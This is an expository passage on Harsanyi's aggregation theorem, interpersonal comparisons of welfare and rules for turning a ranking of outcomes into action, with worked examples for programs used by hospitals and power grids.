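- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

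The last premise applies the Pareto principle to lotteries. Economists call it ex ante Pareto because it concerns people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. Harsanyi stated his premises in terms of preferences, and John Broome later restated them in terms of what is good for people, both without mentioning addition.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem for two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. Each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. The moral scale runs from 0, when both get a coconut, to 1, when both get a banana. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. The problem is to find *x*, the moral utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

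1. Compare two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them a coconut. In the "apart" toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Both tosses give Ann a half chance of an apple and Bob a half chance of a strawberry. They are equally good for each person, so ex ante Pareto makes them equally good overall.
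2. The together toss has a moral utility of x/2, because tails is worth 0. The apart toss is worth half of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". So x is the sum of the moral utilities of those two outcomes.
3. For Ann, an apple is exactly as good as a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. If Bob has a coconut throughout, ex ante Pareto makes the apple and the lottery equally good overall. Let w be the moral utility of "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob". Then "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" is worth wa.
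4. The same reasoning for Bob gives vs, where v is the moral utility of "coconut for Ann, banana for Bob".

The result is x = wa + vs, a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob, an assumption Harsanyi did not state openly until 1992. Mathematicians have since proved his version without it, but the weights are then not unique.

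Even with it, the premises require only that w and v be positive. If there is one banana and one coconut to hand out, the theorem doesn't determine who should get the banana, just as the lotteries didn't determine whether Maya or Tom should get the orchestra job.

Rescaling the utilities can hide the weights. If w is 0.7 and v is 0.3, running Ann's scale from 0 to 0.7 and Bob's from 0 to 0.3 turns the formula into a plain sum, but the choice of units now determines how much each person counts. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore describes Harsanyi's results as derivations of "weighted utilitarian" rules. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, agrees.

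Equal weights require impartiality, the further premise that swapping two people's levels of welfare makes an outcome neither better nor worse. This premise makes sense only if one can already tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off. Economists have proposed several rules for setting the weights, and Harsanyi thought that people who accept his premises must use some set of weights. He compared this to probability, where a rational person acts as if they had assigned odds to every hypothesis, however poor their evidence. Similarly, a program that meets the premises acts as if it had a rate of exchange between Ann's gains and Bob's, even if nobody wrote one into the code.

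### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Sen and Weymark raised a different objection, which applies even if the weights are equal. Ann's utilities represent how good various lotteries are for her, but utilitarians want to add up welfare. Her utility might rise with her welfare without being proportional to it.

Suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. One option gives two people welfare of 16 and 0, and another gives them 7 each. Utilitarianism supports the unequal option because it has more total welfare, 16 against 14, but Harsanyi's theorem supports the equal option because it has more total utility, about 5.3 against 4. Adding square roots is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

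Other relationships between utility and welfare give other rules. If utility is the logarithm of welfare, adding utilities ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying welfare, so option C comes first, as it did under Nash welfare. If utility is proportional to welfare, option A comes first. The theorem doesn't determine which relationship a programmer should choose.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) write in *The utilitarian relevance of the aggregation theorem* that Sen thought one of Harsanyi's theorems was about utilitarianism only "in a rather limited sense" and the other was "primarily a representation theorem", meaning a proof that certain numbers can describe a ranking. They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse this critique without examining it further, while those who worked along utilitarian lines made little effort to answer it. Harsanyi did answer,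 writing that adding up lottery-based utilities while refusing to call them welfare was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", but Greaves thinks he missed the point.

Harsanyi could have given a better reply. Suppose two people, whose utility is the square root of their welfare, can either have 7 units of welfare each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 16 and the other 0. A program that adds up welfare will choose the toss, because the total is 16 however the coin falls, compared with 14 for the certain option. But the certain option is better for each person, because it gives them a utility of about 2.6, while the toss gives them an expected utility of 2. So the program chooses the option that is worse for both people, which violates ex ante Pareto.

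A utilitarian can avoid this by arguing that the toss is better for each person, because its expected welfare is 8. The general claim, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, is that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. If this is true, utility is a linear function of welfare and the theorem yields a weighted sum of welfare. But the hypothesis is hard to believe, as Broome points out. It implies that a guaranteed life with welfare of 50 is worse than a coin toss between lives with welfare of 101 and 0.

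Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for risk neutrality. Given Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, everyone's utility must depend on welfare in the same way, so there is one correct attitude to risk for everybody. Neutrality is a plausible candidate because it lies between caution and daring. However, they describe the requirement that everyone share one attitude as incredible, and a reader who agrees could equally well take this as a reason to doubt the premises.

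Broome's own defence is that people may have a clear idea of which of two lives is better, but not of how much better it is. Bernoulli's hypothesis can then serve as a definition of amounts of welfare. Greaves develops this with the example of cubic packages. Anyone can see which of two is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume. If "twice as much welfare" was just as indeterminate before decision theory, Harsanyi was entitled to use lotteries to make it precise, and he cannot have confused utility with some other quantity that "welfare" already named. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse points to a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not accept the proposal.

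This may answer the charge that Harsanyi changed the subject, but a hospital still has to choose how to measure benefit. Suppose patients with chronic pain think that two years in pain are as good as one healthy year, which puts a year in pain at 0.5. The same patients would accept an operation that either cures or kills only if the chance of a cure is at least 80 per cent, which puts life in pain at 0.8. If every patient counts equally, relieving three of them for a year is worth 1.5 healthy years on the first measure and 0.6 on the second. If the hospital could instead give a dying patient one healthy year, the first measure would favour the three patients in pain and the second would favour the dying patient. Harsanyi's premises support the second measure, provided the patients are right about which gambles are good for them.

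### Tossing a coin for an indivisible good

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged the premise that the moral ranking obeys the expected-utility conditions. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single dose of a drug. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0, and the two outcomes are equally good. The independence condition then implies that tossing a coin for the dose is no better than handing it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

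Harsanyi answered in 1975 that the conditions of rationality apply to social decisions as much as to private ones. He argued that anyone who finds the sum of utilities not egalitarian enough should reject ex ante Pareto rather than those conditions, though that would often mean putting equality ahead of humanitarian concerns.

Diamond's preference also creates a practical difficulty. Suppose a program ranks tossing the coin above giving Ann the dose, and the coin comes up for Ann. The program can now give her the dose or toss again. If it applies the same ranking, it will toss again every time and never hand over the dose. To stop, it has to take into account that Bob has already had his chance, so it can no longer rank options only by what will happen next.

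Another way to accommodate Diamond is to include fairness in the description of the outcome. An outcome in which Bob loses a fair toss is then better than one in which he loses because an official picked Ann, so the toss can rank above the official's choice without violating independence. But someone has to specify in the program how bad it is for Bob to be passed over.

*Social welfare functions and fairness* traces the problem to Harsanyi's decision to rank uncertain prospects. On this account, a coin toss is a procedure for allocating the dose, but people mistake it for a prospect because it has the same form, and so they confuse attitudes to uncertainty with attitudes to fairness. A programmer who accepted this would need separate standards for allocations and procedures.

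### Prospects or final outcomes

The opposite objection to ex ante Pareto is that it doesn't account for how people's fortunes are related. The first step of the proof treats a coin toss that gives both people what they want or neither as exactly as good as one that always leaves one of them with a coconut. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality of welfare for its own sake has a principled reason to reject this equivalence.

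Under uncertainty, a program can calculate each person's expected utility and then combine the results, which evaluates people's prospects. Or it can combine everyone's utilities within each possible outcome and then take the expected value, which evaluates final outcomes. The table compares the two orders when utilities are added and when they are multiplied.

| Option | Sum, in either order | Product, judging prospects | Product, judging final outcomes |
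|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss: one gets 1, the other 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coin toss: both get 1 or both get 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If we add utilities, all three options tie whether we judge prospects or final outcomes. If we multiply them, judging prospects ranks the toss for the dose above giving it to Ann, as Diamond wanted, but ranks the two tosses equally. Judging final outcomes ranks the shared toss first, but ranks the toss for the dose no higher than giving it to Ann. Harsanyi's theorem shows that, under its conditions, only a weighted sum can both respect everyone's prospects and rank lotteries by the expected value of their outcomes.

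Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that a planner should decide as they would with full information, and so should judge final outcomes. Suppose a coin toss will leave one person with 16 and the other with 0, and the alternative is 7 each. If both people are neutral about risk, both prefer the toss. But a planner who thinks 7 each is better than either unequal result knows that, however the coin lands, they would wish they had chosen 7 each. Choosing 7 each, though, means refusing a gamble that everyone affected wants to take.

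Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont give a reason to distrust some unanimous preferences about prospects, whatever one thinks of equality. People have authority over their own tastes, but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. Two neighbours may both want to take a dispute to court because each is 90 per cent sure of winning. They can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason to think the trial is better than a settlement.

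### Undecided planners and wider contexts

Harsanyi also assumed that everyone, including the planner, can rank any two lotteries. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a person can have several utility functions, and judges one lottery at least as good as another only if all of those functions agree. Suppose some people think policy A is better than policy B and the rest can't decide. The usual Pareto principle doesn't apply, because not everyone thinks A is at least as good as B. But nobody thinks B is at least as good as A, so Kurata and Nakamura require that the planner not think so either.

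They prove that, if all the utility functions rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way, this requirement means that for every way of picking one utility function from each person, the planner must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of those picked. In earlier work, Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon had allowed the planner to discard some of these combinations.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob are both unsure how to weigh pain relief against alertness, and find any weight on pain relief between 30 and 70 per cent reasonable. If the planner must satisfy both the usual Pareto principle and the new one, the planner must keep exactly that range. The result still doesn't determine how much Ann counts relative to Bob.

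*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) does determine the weights, by specifying which other options may affect the ranking. If only the available options matter, each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst available option to 1 for their best. If possible but unavailable options matter too, the scale runs from the worst to the best of all possible options.

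Peitler and Schlag discuss an example in which the choice of scale determines whether a child lives. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and doctors cure the fifth. If the scale covers only x and y, then x scores 4 and y scores 1, because losing one toy takes a child from 1 to 0. If it also covers possible outcomes in which each of the other children dies, a lost toy makes almost no difference, so y scores nearly 5 and x scores 4. Within this single choice, both scales satisfy Harsanyi's premises, so the premises don't determine which option to choose.

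### Which premises are moral

Harsanyi (1979), in *Bayesian Decision Theory, Rule Utilitarianism, And Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, claimed that expected-utility maximisation together with the Pareto requirement "inescapably entails" a utilitarian theory of morality. Only the premise that each person's own ranking satisfies the expected-utility conditions is plausibly a requirement of rationality alone, and Allais showed that many people violate even that. Applying the same conditions to the moral ranking is a moral commitment, because it implies that a fair chance has no value apart from the outcomes. Ex ante Pareto is also a moral commitment, because it implies that equality between people can never outweigh prospects that are better for everyone. The weights on people's utilities, and the equal chances in the observer argument, are judgements about how much each person counts.

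Harsanyi's theorem does restrict which of these moral views people can combine. A hospital board might want its program to respect every unanimous preference among treatments with known risks, maximise the expected value of outcomes, and give priority to patients with the least welfare. The program can do all three only if patients' own utilities rise more slowly at higher levels of welfare. If patients are neutral about risks to their welfare, the board has to give up one of these aims.

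## Comparing welfare between people, 1970 to 2026

Harsanyi's theorem leaves open how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen formally asked which aggregation functions we can use if we can make only certain comparisons between people. Sen, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and Kevin Roberts worked out most of the answer over the next ten years.

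Sen used welfare numbers instead of orderings as the input to the aggregation function, and asked which features of the numbers are meaningful. Each kind of comparison between people permits certain changes of scale, just as one person's utilities do. We can use an aggregation function only if its ranking stays the same under all of these changes.

Suppose we can tell who is better off than whom, but not by how much. We could then replace everyone's welfare numbers with their logarithms without losing anything we know. Among the options A (10, 10, 1), B (5, 5, 5) and C (8, 8, 3), A has the highest sum before this change and C has the highest sum after it, as in the last section. The worst-off person does best in B both times, so we can rank the options by their worst-off person but not by their sum.

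Now suppose we can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels. We could then add 10 to the third person's welfare in every option, which leaves the ranking by sum unchanged. But the worst-off person now has 10 in A, 5 in B and 8 in C, so A replaces B as the best option when we rank by the worst-off person's welfare.

### What each kind of comparison allows

The table applies when the function works for any set of welfare numbers, ranks an option higher if everyone is better off in it, ranks two options the same way regardless of any third, treats people alike, and does not jump when the numbers change very slightly.

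| What we can compare between people | Permitted changes of scale | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Multiply each person's numbers by their own positive factor and add their own constant | None; only dictatorship if the rule need not treat people alike |
| Levels | Apply the same increasing function to everyone's numbers | The welfare of whoever holds a fixed rank, such as the worst-off |
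| Units, meaning gains and losses | Multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive factor and add a separate constant for each person | The sum; weighted sums if the rule need not treat people alike |
| Levels and units | Multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive factor and add the same constant | The average adjusted for inequality, including the plain average and the worst-off |
| Ratios, on a scale with a fixed zero | Multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive factor | Many more, including the product and sums of powers |

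The top row applies even to utilities that come from lotteries. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, note that Sen extended Arrow's impossibility theorem to this case in 1970. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that the size of a gap between two utilities is meaningful only relative to another gap. Comparing gaps requires at least three options, but the independence condition lets the function use the utilities of only two at a time. If Maya rates X at 3 and Y at 1, a permitted change of scale can turn those numbers into 300 and 2, or any other pair in the same order.

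D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, compared utilitarianism with leximin. Both rules satisfy independence and treat people alike, and both count it as an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. Both also ignore people whom the choice doesn't affect. The two rules differ only in the comparisons they need, which are units for utilitarianism and levels for leximin. (Leximin is missing from the table because small changes in welfare can make its ranking jump.)

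D'Aspremont and Gevers thought that once someone allows comparisons between people, the natural assumption is that both levels and units are comparable. On that assumption, both rules are available, so choosing between them requires a reason other than facts about measurement.

Even this much comparability imposes odd limits. Roberts considers a rule that ranks welfare levels of (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Halving everyone's numbers and adding 5 turns this into a comparison of (10, 10) with (9, 12). Doubling them and subtracting 10 gives (10, 10) and (6, 18). The rule must therefore rank all four as equally good, so it can't penalize inequality more heavily as inequality grows. Its rankings also can't depend on whether everyone is destitute or rich, because adding the same constant to everyone's welfare doesn't change them.

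A fixed zero removes these limits but leaves more rules to choose from. Berdoz and Wattenhofer write the surviving rules as power means, which raise each person's welfare to a power q, take the average, and then take the q-th root. For the options A, B and C, setting q to 1 gives the average and picks A. As q approaches 0, the mean approaches the rule that multiplies welfare, which picks C. Setting q to −2 picks B. Even with better information about welfare, a programmer therefore still has to make a moral choice about which rule to use.

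The reason a comparison is missing also matters. Roberts distinguishes meaningless comparisons from meaningful ones for which nobody has the data. If only the data are missing, the programmer can try to estimate them. It would be strange for a hospital to disregard everyone except its worst-off patient just because it hasn't yet surveyed the others.

### Two people and three options

Suppose Person 1 values X, Y and Z at 100, 40 and 0, and Person 2 values them at 0, 8 and 10. The table shows the sum of their values under three different scales.

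| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Raw sum | Each person scaled from 0 to 1 | Person 2's numbers multiplied by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | **100** | 1 + 0 = 1 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| Y | 40 | 8 | 48 | 0.4 + 0.8 = **1.2** | 40 + 240 = 280 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 300 = **300** |

The winner changes from X to Y to Z, even though Person 1 always prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and Person 2 always prefers the reverse. As with Maya and Tom, their choices among lotteries also stay the same.

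The result depends on how many of Person 1's points are worth one of Person 2's. X wins if this exchange rate is below 7.5, Y wins between 7.5 and 20, and Z wins above 20. Person 1's range is ten times as wide as Person 2's, so scaling both ranges to run from 0 to 1 sets the rate at 10, and Y wins.

A rough estimate may therefore be enough. If everyone agrees that the rate lies between 9 and 15, they can choose Y without settling the exact figure. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions. If Zara's family is healthy and safe while Juan's is dying of haemorrhagic fever, few people would doubt that Zara is better off. Such crude judgements can support disaster relief, or the quarantine of a few people to protect millions, but they don't help when two people live in similar circumstances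 and want different things.

People may also disagree about the rate. Suppose one judge puts it at 5 and another at 45. The average is 25, which favours Z. But if the judges had instead stated how many of Person 2's points equal one of Person 1's, they would have said 1/5 and 1/45. Those average 1/9, which means a rate of 9 and favours Y. The geometric mean gives a rate of 15 either way. *Objective Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1995) studies how to merge conflicting comparisons. It proves that, under mild conditions, anyone who can compare only levels and differences has to adopt a single judge's view. On a ratio scale, the merged comparisons must be products of the judges' numbers, each raised to some power.

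### Ways of fixing the scale

One method scales each person's utility from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, then adds the results. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. It uses only what each person's choices reveal, and gives everyone the same maximum influence. But it treats the gap between worst and best as equal for everyone, even though it can be a matter of life and death for one person and a choice of paint colour for another.

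The scale also depends on which options are on the list. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who write control software for power grids and other physical systems, shows this with costs, where lower is better. Options x, y and z give two people costs of (2, 4), (4, 2) and (3, 3). Each person's costs have a range of 2, and dividing the costs by that range and adding them gives both x and y a total of 3.

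If only z changes, so that it costs (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6. The total for x is 2/3 + 4/6 = 4/3, and the total for y is 4/3 + 2/6 = 5/3, so x wins. Option z is now so bad for the second person that dividing by their range shrinks their difference between x and y. The costs of x and y haven't changed, and z doesn't win. Hall and colleagues warn that anyone who can add or alter such an option can manipulate the ranking.

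Changing the list of possible outcomes can reverse a clear result. In Peitler and Schlag's example, the choice of list determines whether a child lives. A programmer can prevent this by fixing the full list in advance, but then has to decide how bad its worst outcome should be.

Under **equal variance**, a program divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation, which measures how far the numbers typically lie from their average, instead of by their range. This makes the scale less dependent on a single extreme option. In the example, it sets the exchange rate at about 9.5, so Y still wins. But irrelevant options can still affect the result. With the tutorial's costs, x and y tie before the change to z, and score about 3.2 and 4.0 after it. Listing Y twice also lowers the exchange rate to 9.3, whereas duplicates don't affect the range. And if some people really do have more at stake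 across most of the options, equal variance scales their concerns down.

**Money.** Willingness to pay puts everyone on one scale, and people reveal it whenever they buy something. Suppose the numbers for X, Y and Z are pounds. Person 1 would pay £100 to have X rather than Z, and Person 2 would pay £10 to have Z rather than X, so the sum favours X. But Person 1 may offer more only because they are richer. If Person 1 has 30 times the income, and the welfare from an extra pound falls in proportion to income, each of Person 2's pounds counts for as much welfare as 30 of Person 1's, and the weighted sum favours Z. Pivato objects that adding up money favours the rich for this reason, and lets a wealthy minority buy the policy it prefers.

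Some economists answer that the winners could compensate the losers. Person 1 could pay Person 2 £50 to accept X, and both would then prefer X with the payment to Z. If Person 1 actually pays, both are better off, so nobody needs to compare their welfare. But the principle that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 requires only that compensation be possible. If Person 1 doesn't pay, Person 2 is worse off, and someone has to judge whether Person 1's gain justifies that loss.

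A planner could instead measure how much people have of things that almost everyone needs, such as health, income and freedom. John Rawls proposed a list of "primary goods", and health economists use quality-adjusted life years. Pivato points out that a planner who wants to maximise one number must combine these goods into an index, and asks why the same index should apply to people with very different aims. For example, a stiff finger may end a pianist's career but hardly affect a singer. An index that gives the stiffness equal weight for both ignores this difference, but adjusting the weight for each person requires comparing their welfare, which the index was meant to avoid.

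### A common unit

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that comparisons between people seemed to lack an "outside thing" that both people could measure. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (August 2026), Caradonna and Raines propose a general way to supply one.

In their simplest case, everyone's utility is the amount of one good plus some function of the other goods, so the value of that good does not depend on what else people have. Giving each person t more units of it raises each person's utility by t, so the good can serve as a common unit for measuring utility.

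The measuring stick needn't be a physical good. It can be a family of changes to the state of the world, written φₜ, where t is the size of the change. A change of size zero does nothing, and a change of size t followed by one of size s has the same effect as a change of size t + s. The family is a unit for a utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x in which the change is possible. Increasing every quantity of goods by the same percentage is one such family. Caradonna and Raines call people's utilities comparable if a single family is a unit for all of them.

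They prove that every smooth utility function has a unit of this kind, and that choosing the unit determines the function up to a constant. But some sets of utility functions share no unit, such as when two people rank everything the same way but one's numbers are the squares of the other's. Under a mild technical condition, a common unit exists exactly when, at every state, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same positive rate. If every change would hurt somebody, no choice of numbers can make those people comparable.

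Caradonna and Raines prove that, given a common unit, a planner must aggregate utilities by adding them up if the planner uses only comparisons that the unit supports, treats people alike, respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options. Sen and his successors had assumed that units were comparable, but Caradonna and Raines replace that assumption with a checkable condition on people's utilities.

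They then apply the theory to lotteries with money prizes. Suppose Ann and Ben will each receive whatever a lottery pays, which is £0, £50 or £100. Ann's utilities for these amounts are 0, 0.5 and 1. Ben is more cautious, and his are 0, 0.8 and 1. One option gives each of them £50 for certain, which is worth 0.5 to Ann and 0.8 to Ben. The other gives a 65 per cent chance of £100 each and otherwise nothing, which is worth 0.65 to each.

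| Change that counts as one unit for both | Resulting rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 percentage point of probability from £0 to £100 | Relative utilitarianism, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1 | Tie |
| Move 1 point from £0 to £50 | Harsanyi's weighted sum, with Ann's gains counting 1.6 times as much as Ben's | The gamble |
| Move 1 point from £50 to £100 | Harsanyi's weighted sum, with Ben's gains counting 2.5 times as much as Ann's | £50 for certain |
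| Raise the probability of every prize above £0 by the same percentage | Nash welfare | The gamble |

The weights depend on how much a change adds to each person's utility. Moving one percentage point of probability from £0 to £50 adds 0.005 to Ann's utility and 0.008 to Ben's. Treating these gains as equal makes each unit of Ann's utility count 1.6 times as much as a unit of Ben's. The last row gives Nash welfare because its change multiplies everyone's utility by the same factor. This adds the same amount to the logarithm of each person's utility, and adding the logarithms ranks options the same way as multiplying the utilities.

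If a group has enough people with sufficiently varied preferences, every common unit is a fixed shift of probability, a proportional shift away from the worst prize, or a mixture of the two. This partly answers Sen and Weymark's objection that there is no particular reason to add lottery-based utilities rather than some other scale. The theory excludes most other scales, such as the square roots of those utilities. But it allows both the utilities and their logarithms, and the choice between these two alone changed the winner from A to C.

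The theory also allows different exchange rates between people. Persons 1 and 2 disagree about X, Y and Z, but both welcome some shifts of probability towards Y. Moving 1 percentage point from X and 2 from Z to Y adds 0.2 to Person 1's expected number and 0.04 to Person 2's. If that shift counts as the same gain for both people, the exchange rate is 5 and X ranks first. Using a shift of 3 points from X and 7 from Z instead makes the rate 10, and Y ranks first. Using 1 from X and 3 from Z makes it 30, and Z ranks first. Neither person's preferences determine which shift should be the unit for measuring both people's welfare. Caradonna and Raines accept that when several units are available, choosing one requires further economic or normative considerations.

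They also don't claim that comparable utilities measure what people feel. If two people rank every state of the world identically, their utilities in a common unit are the same up to a constant, even if one feels everything ten times as strongly. Someone who thinks welfare consists of pleasure would want to count that difference.

In their tax example, the better policy depends on whether welfare is measured in money or in another unit. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of them, respectively, on one good and the rest on a second. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. When the unit is an equal percentage increase in all consumption, the households lose a total of 0.65 from a tax on the first good and 0.88 from a tax on the second, so the government should tax the first. When each household's welfare is measured in money at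 fixed reference prices, the total losses are 1.55 and 1.31, so it should tax the second.

The money measure gives a 1 per cent loss to the richest household three times as much weight as the same loss to the household that spends least on the first good. Caradonna and Raines show that no common unit could produce those money figures, and call the sum of the figures incoherent. The percentage unit avoids this fault, but it treats a 1 per cent loss as equally bad for rich and poor. A government that thought the loss was worse for the poor would have to justify that view from outside the theory.

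### Comparability as a design decision

Engineers already use these rules without calling them theories of justice. Hall and colleagues cite data networks, where software has long shared capacity across the internet by proportional fairness, a form of Nash welfare. They argue that engineers should state which comparisons justify their choice of rule, and set out four steps:

1. Define the possible outcomes and what each outcome costs each person.
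2. Decide which costs are comparable between people, which limits the available rules.
3. Set what the rule leaves open, such as people's weights, the benchmark for Nash welfare, or the importance of inequality.
4. Compute the best outcome, and report the comparability assumption and the rule as part of the specification.

The main example is rooftop solar power. On a sunny day, households may generate more electricity than the local grid can carry, and the operator has to tell some of them to cut back. The operator can minimise the total cut (the sum rule), minimise the largest cut to any household (the worst-off rule), or maximise the sum of the logarithms of the power it accepts from each household (Nash welfare).

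For example, suppose two households could each generate 10 kilowatts, but one is at the far end of the line, where each kilowatt uses twice as much of the grid's capacity as one from the near household. If the grid accepts x₁ kilowatts from the near household and x₂ from the far one, its capacity limit is x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12.

| Rule | Accepted from near household | Accepted from far household | Total |
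|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total cut | 10 kW | 1 kW | 11 kW |
| Smallest maximum cut | 4 kW | 4 kW | 8 kW |
| Nash welfare | 6 kW | 3 kW | 9 kW |

Minimising the total cut delivers the most solar power, but it almost shuts down one household's solar output because of where the household is on the line. Hall and colleagues suggest this rule when losing a kilowatt matters equally to every household, as it might for identical roofs on the same tariff. They suggest minimising the largest cut when the operator can tell which household is worse affected but not by how much, and maximising Nash welfare when the operator can't verify how much a lost kilowatt matters to each household.

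The reason for using Nash welfare in that case is that rescaling one household's numbers doesn't affect the result. Suppose each lost kilowatt costs the far household three times as much as it costs the near one. Minimising the total cost then means accepting 6 kilowatts from the far household and none from the near one. Nash welfare still accepts 6 from the near household and 3 from the far one.

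But Nash welfare measures gains from a benchmark, which in the table is generating nothing. Hall and colleagues also discuss a benchmark at which each household generates only what it uses itself, which lets the operator use measurements of exported power. If the far household uses 2 kilowatts and the near one uses none, this benchmark changes the Nash result to 4 kilowatts from each. With Nash welfare, the operator no longer has to compare what a kilowatt is worth to different households, but does have to decide what each household is entitled to before sharing begins.

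The second design step can also look more factual than it is. Identical roofs and tariffs may show that two households lose the same amount of money, but they don't show that the money matters equally to a pensioner and a banker. If the households are alike in every relevant way, the operator can compare their levels of cost as well as their gains and losses. The engineer can then use either the worst-off rule or the sum, and has to decide how much inequality to accept in return for more solar power.

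Reporting the rule doesn't guarantee that a running system will follow it. Hall and colleagues simulated households with batteries sharing a grid. The program controlling them planned several hours ahead, carried out the first step and then planned again. When they reduced the capacity of one power line, the plan that minimised the largest cost to any household spread the burden across all of them. But as the program kept replanning, the hardest-hit household bore more of the cost than it did under the program that minimised the total cost.

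## From a ranking of outcomes to a choice of action, 1971 to 2026

A program that has combined everyone's welfare into one ranking of outcomes still needs a rule for acting on it. Utilitarians since Sidgwick have mostly used maximisation, the rule that an act is right if no available alternative would do more good, and wrong otherwise. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, argues instead for scalar utilitarianism, the view that acts are better or worse than one another by some amount and that no further fact makes any of them right, wrong or required.

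The main argument is that a utilitarian has no reason to give special weight to a threshold between right and wrong. Suppose morality required the wealthy to give 10 per cent of their income to charity. Going from 9 to 10 per cent would turn a wrong act into a right one, while going from 11 to 12 would only make a right act better. But if 1 per cent is $5,000, the extra money helps the hungry just as much in either case, so a utilitarian who can persuade only one donor has no reason to choose the one near the threshold. Now suppose the required gift is $10,000. Smith is deciding between giving $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. If the threshold mattered in itself, persuading Smith would be more important, yet a utilitarian should persuade Jones, because a dollar more is at stake.

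Norcross thinks maximising draws an equally arbitrary line, since the second-best act may be almost as good as the best. The scalar view also offers an answer to the complaint that utilitarianism asks too much. If a doctor could treat an epidemic in a remote village at great personal risk, a maximiser may have to say that staying at home is wrong. A scalar utilitarian says only that going would be better. Case denies in *Rethinking Demandingness* that this makes the theory less demanding.

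Norcross argues that a theory without "ought" can still guide action, because if one act is better than another, that is already a reason to do it, and a stronger one when the difference is larger. In the same way, people choose cauliflower over pizza for their health without being ordered to. In *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, Lawlor (2009) agrees that a scalar theory can guide action to an extent, but thinks that Norcross underestimates the loss of "ought" and is wrong to call every threshold arbitrary.

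Norcross's reply works better for people than for programs. Someone who learns that giving blood is better than watching television may already want to do good. A program that sorts its options from best to worst, with no further instructions, will store the list and stop. Norcross leaves room for such instructions and suggests that societies could compare rules for getting from "better" to "right" by their results. A designer could compare rules for a machine in the same way, but would then face the same problem with the rules, having to decide whether to adopt the best one or one that was good enough.

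### Rules for choosing

The same numbers can lead to different acts. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) models the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. Each survivor counts as 1 and each death as −1, so pulling the lever leads to a state worth 4 and doing nothing to one worth −4.

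| Rule | What it requires | What it permits here |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No reachable state is better than the final one | Pulling the lever |
| Do no harm | Every harm in the final state would have happened even if the agent had left out some or all of its acts | Doing nothing |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would have prevented any harm in the final state | Neither |

A machine that followed this version of Asimov's law would find no permissible act and might do nothing, which leads to the state worth −4. Designers therefore have to include doing nothing among the options and specify what the machine does when no option is permissible.

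A utilitarian program could instead satisfice, as some researchers have proposed, by taking any option that is good enough. The earlier options A, B and C have welfare totals of 21, 15 and 19, so a threshold of 20 selects A and a threshold of 25 selects nothing. With a threshold of 14, all three pass, and a program that stops at the first acceptable option chooses whichever is listed first. The designer could tell it to take the best acceptable option, but then it would be maximising.

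### Criterion and decision procedure

A maximising program also needs a method for finding the best option, but it need not calculate the consequences of every act. Critics had complained that nobody could apply act utilitarianism in real situations. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they were confusing a criterion, which specifies what makes an act right, with a decision procedure, which an agent uses to choose.

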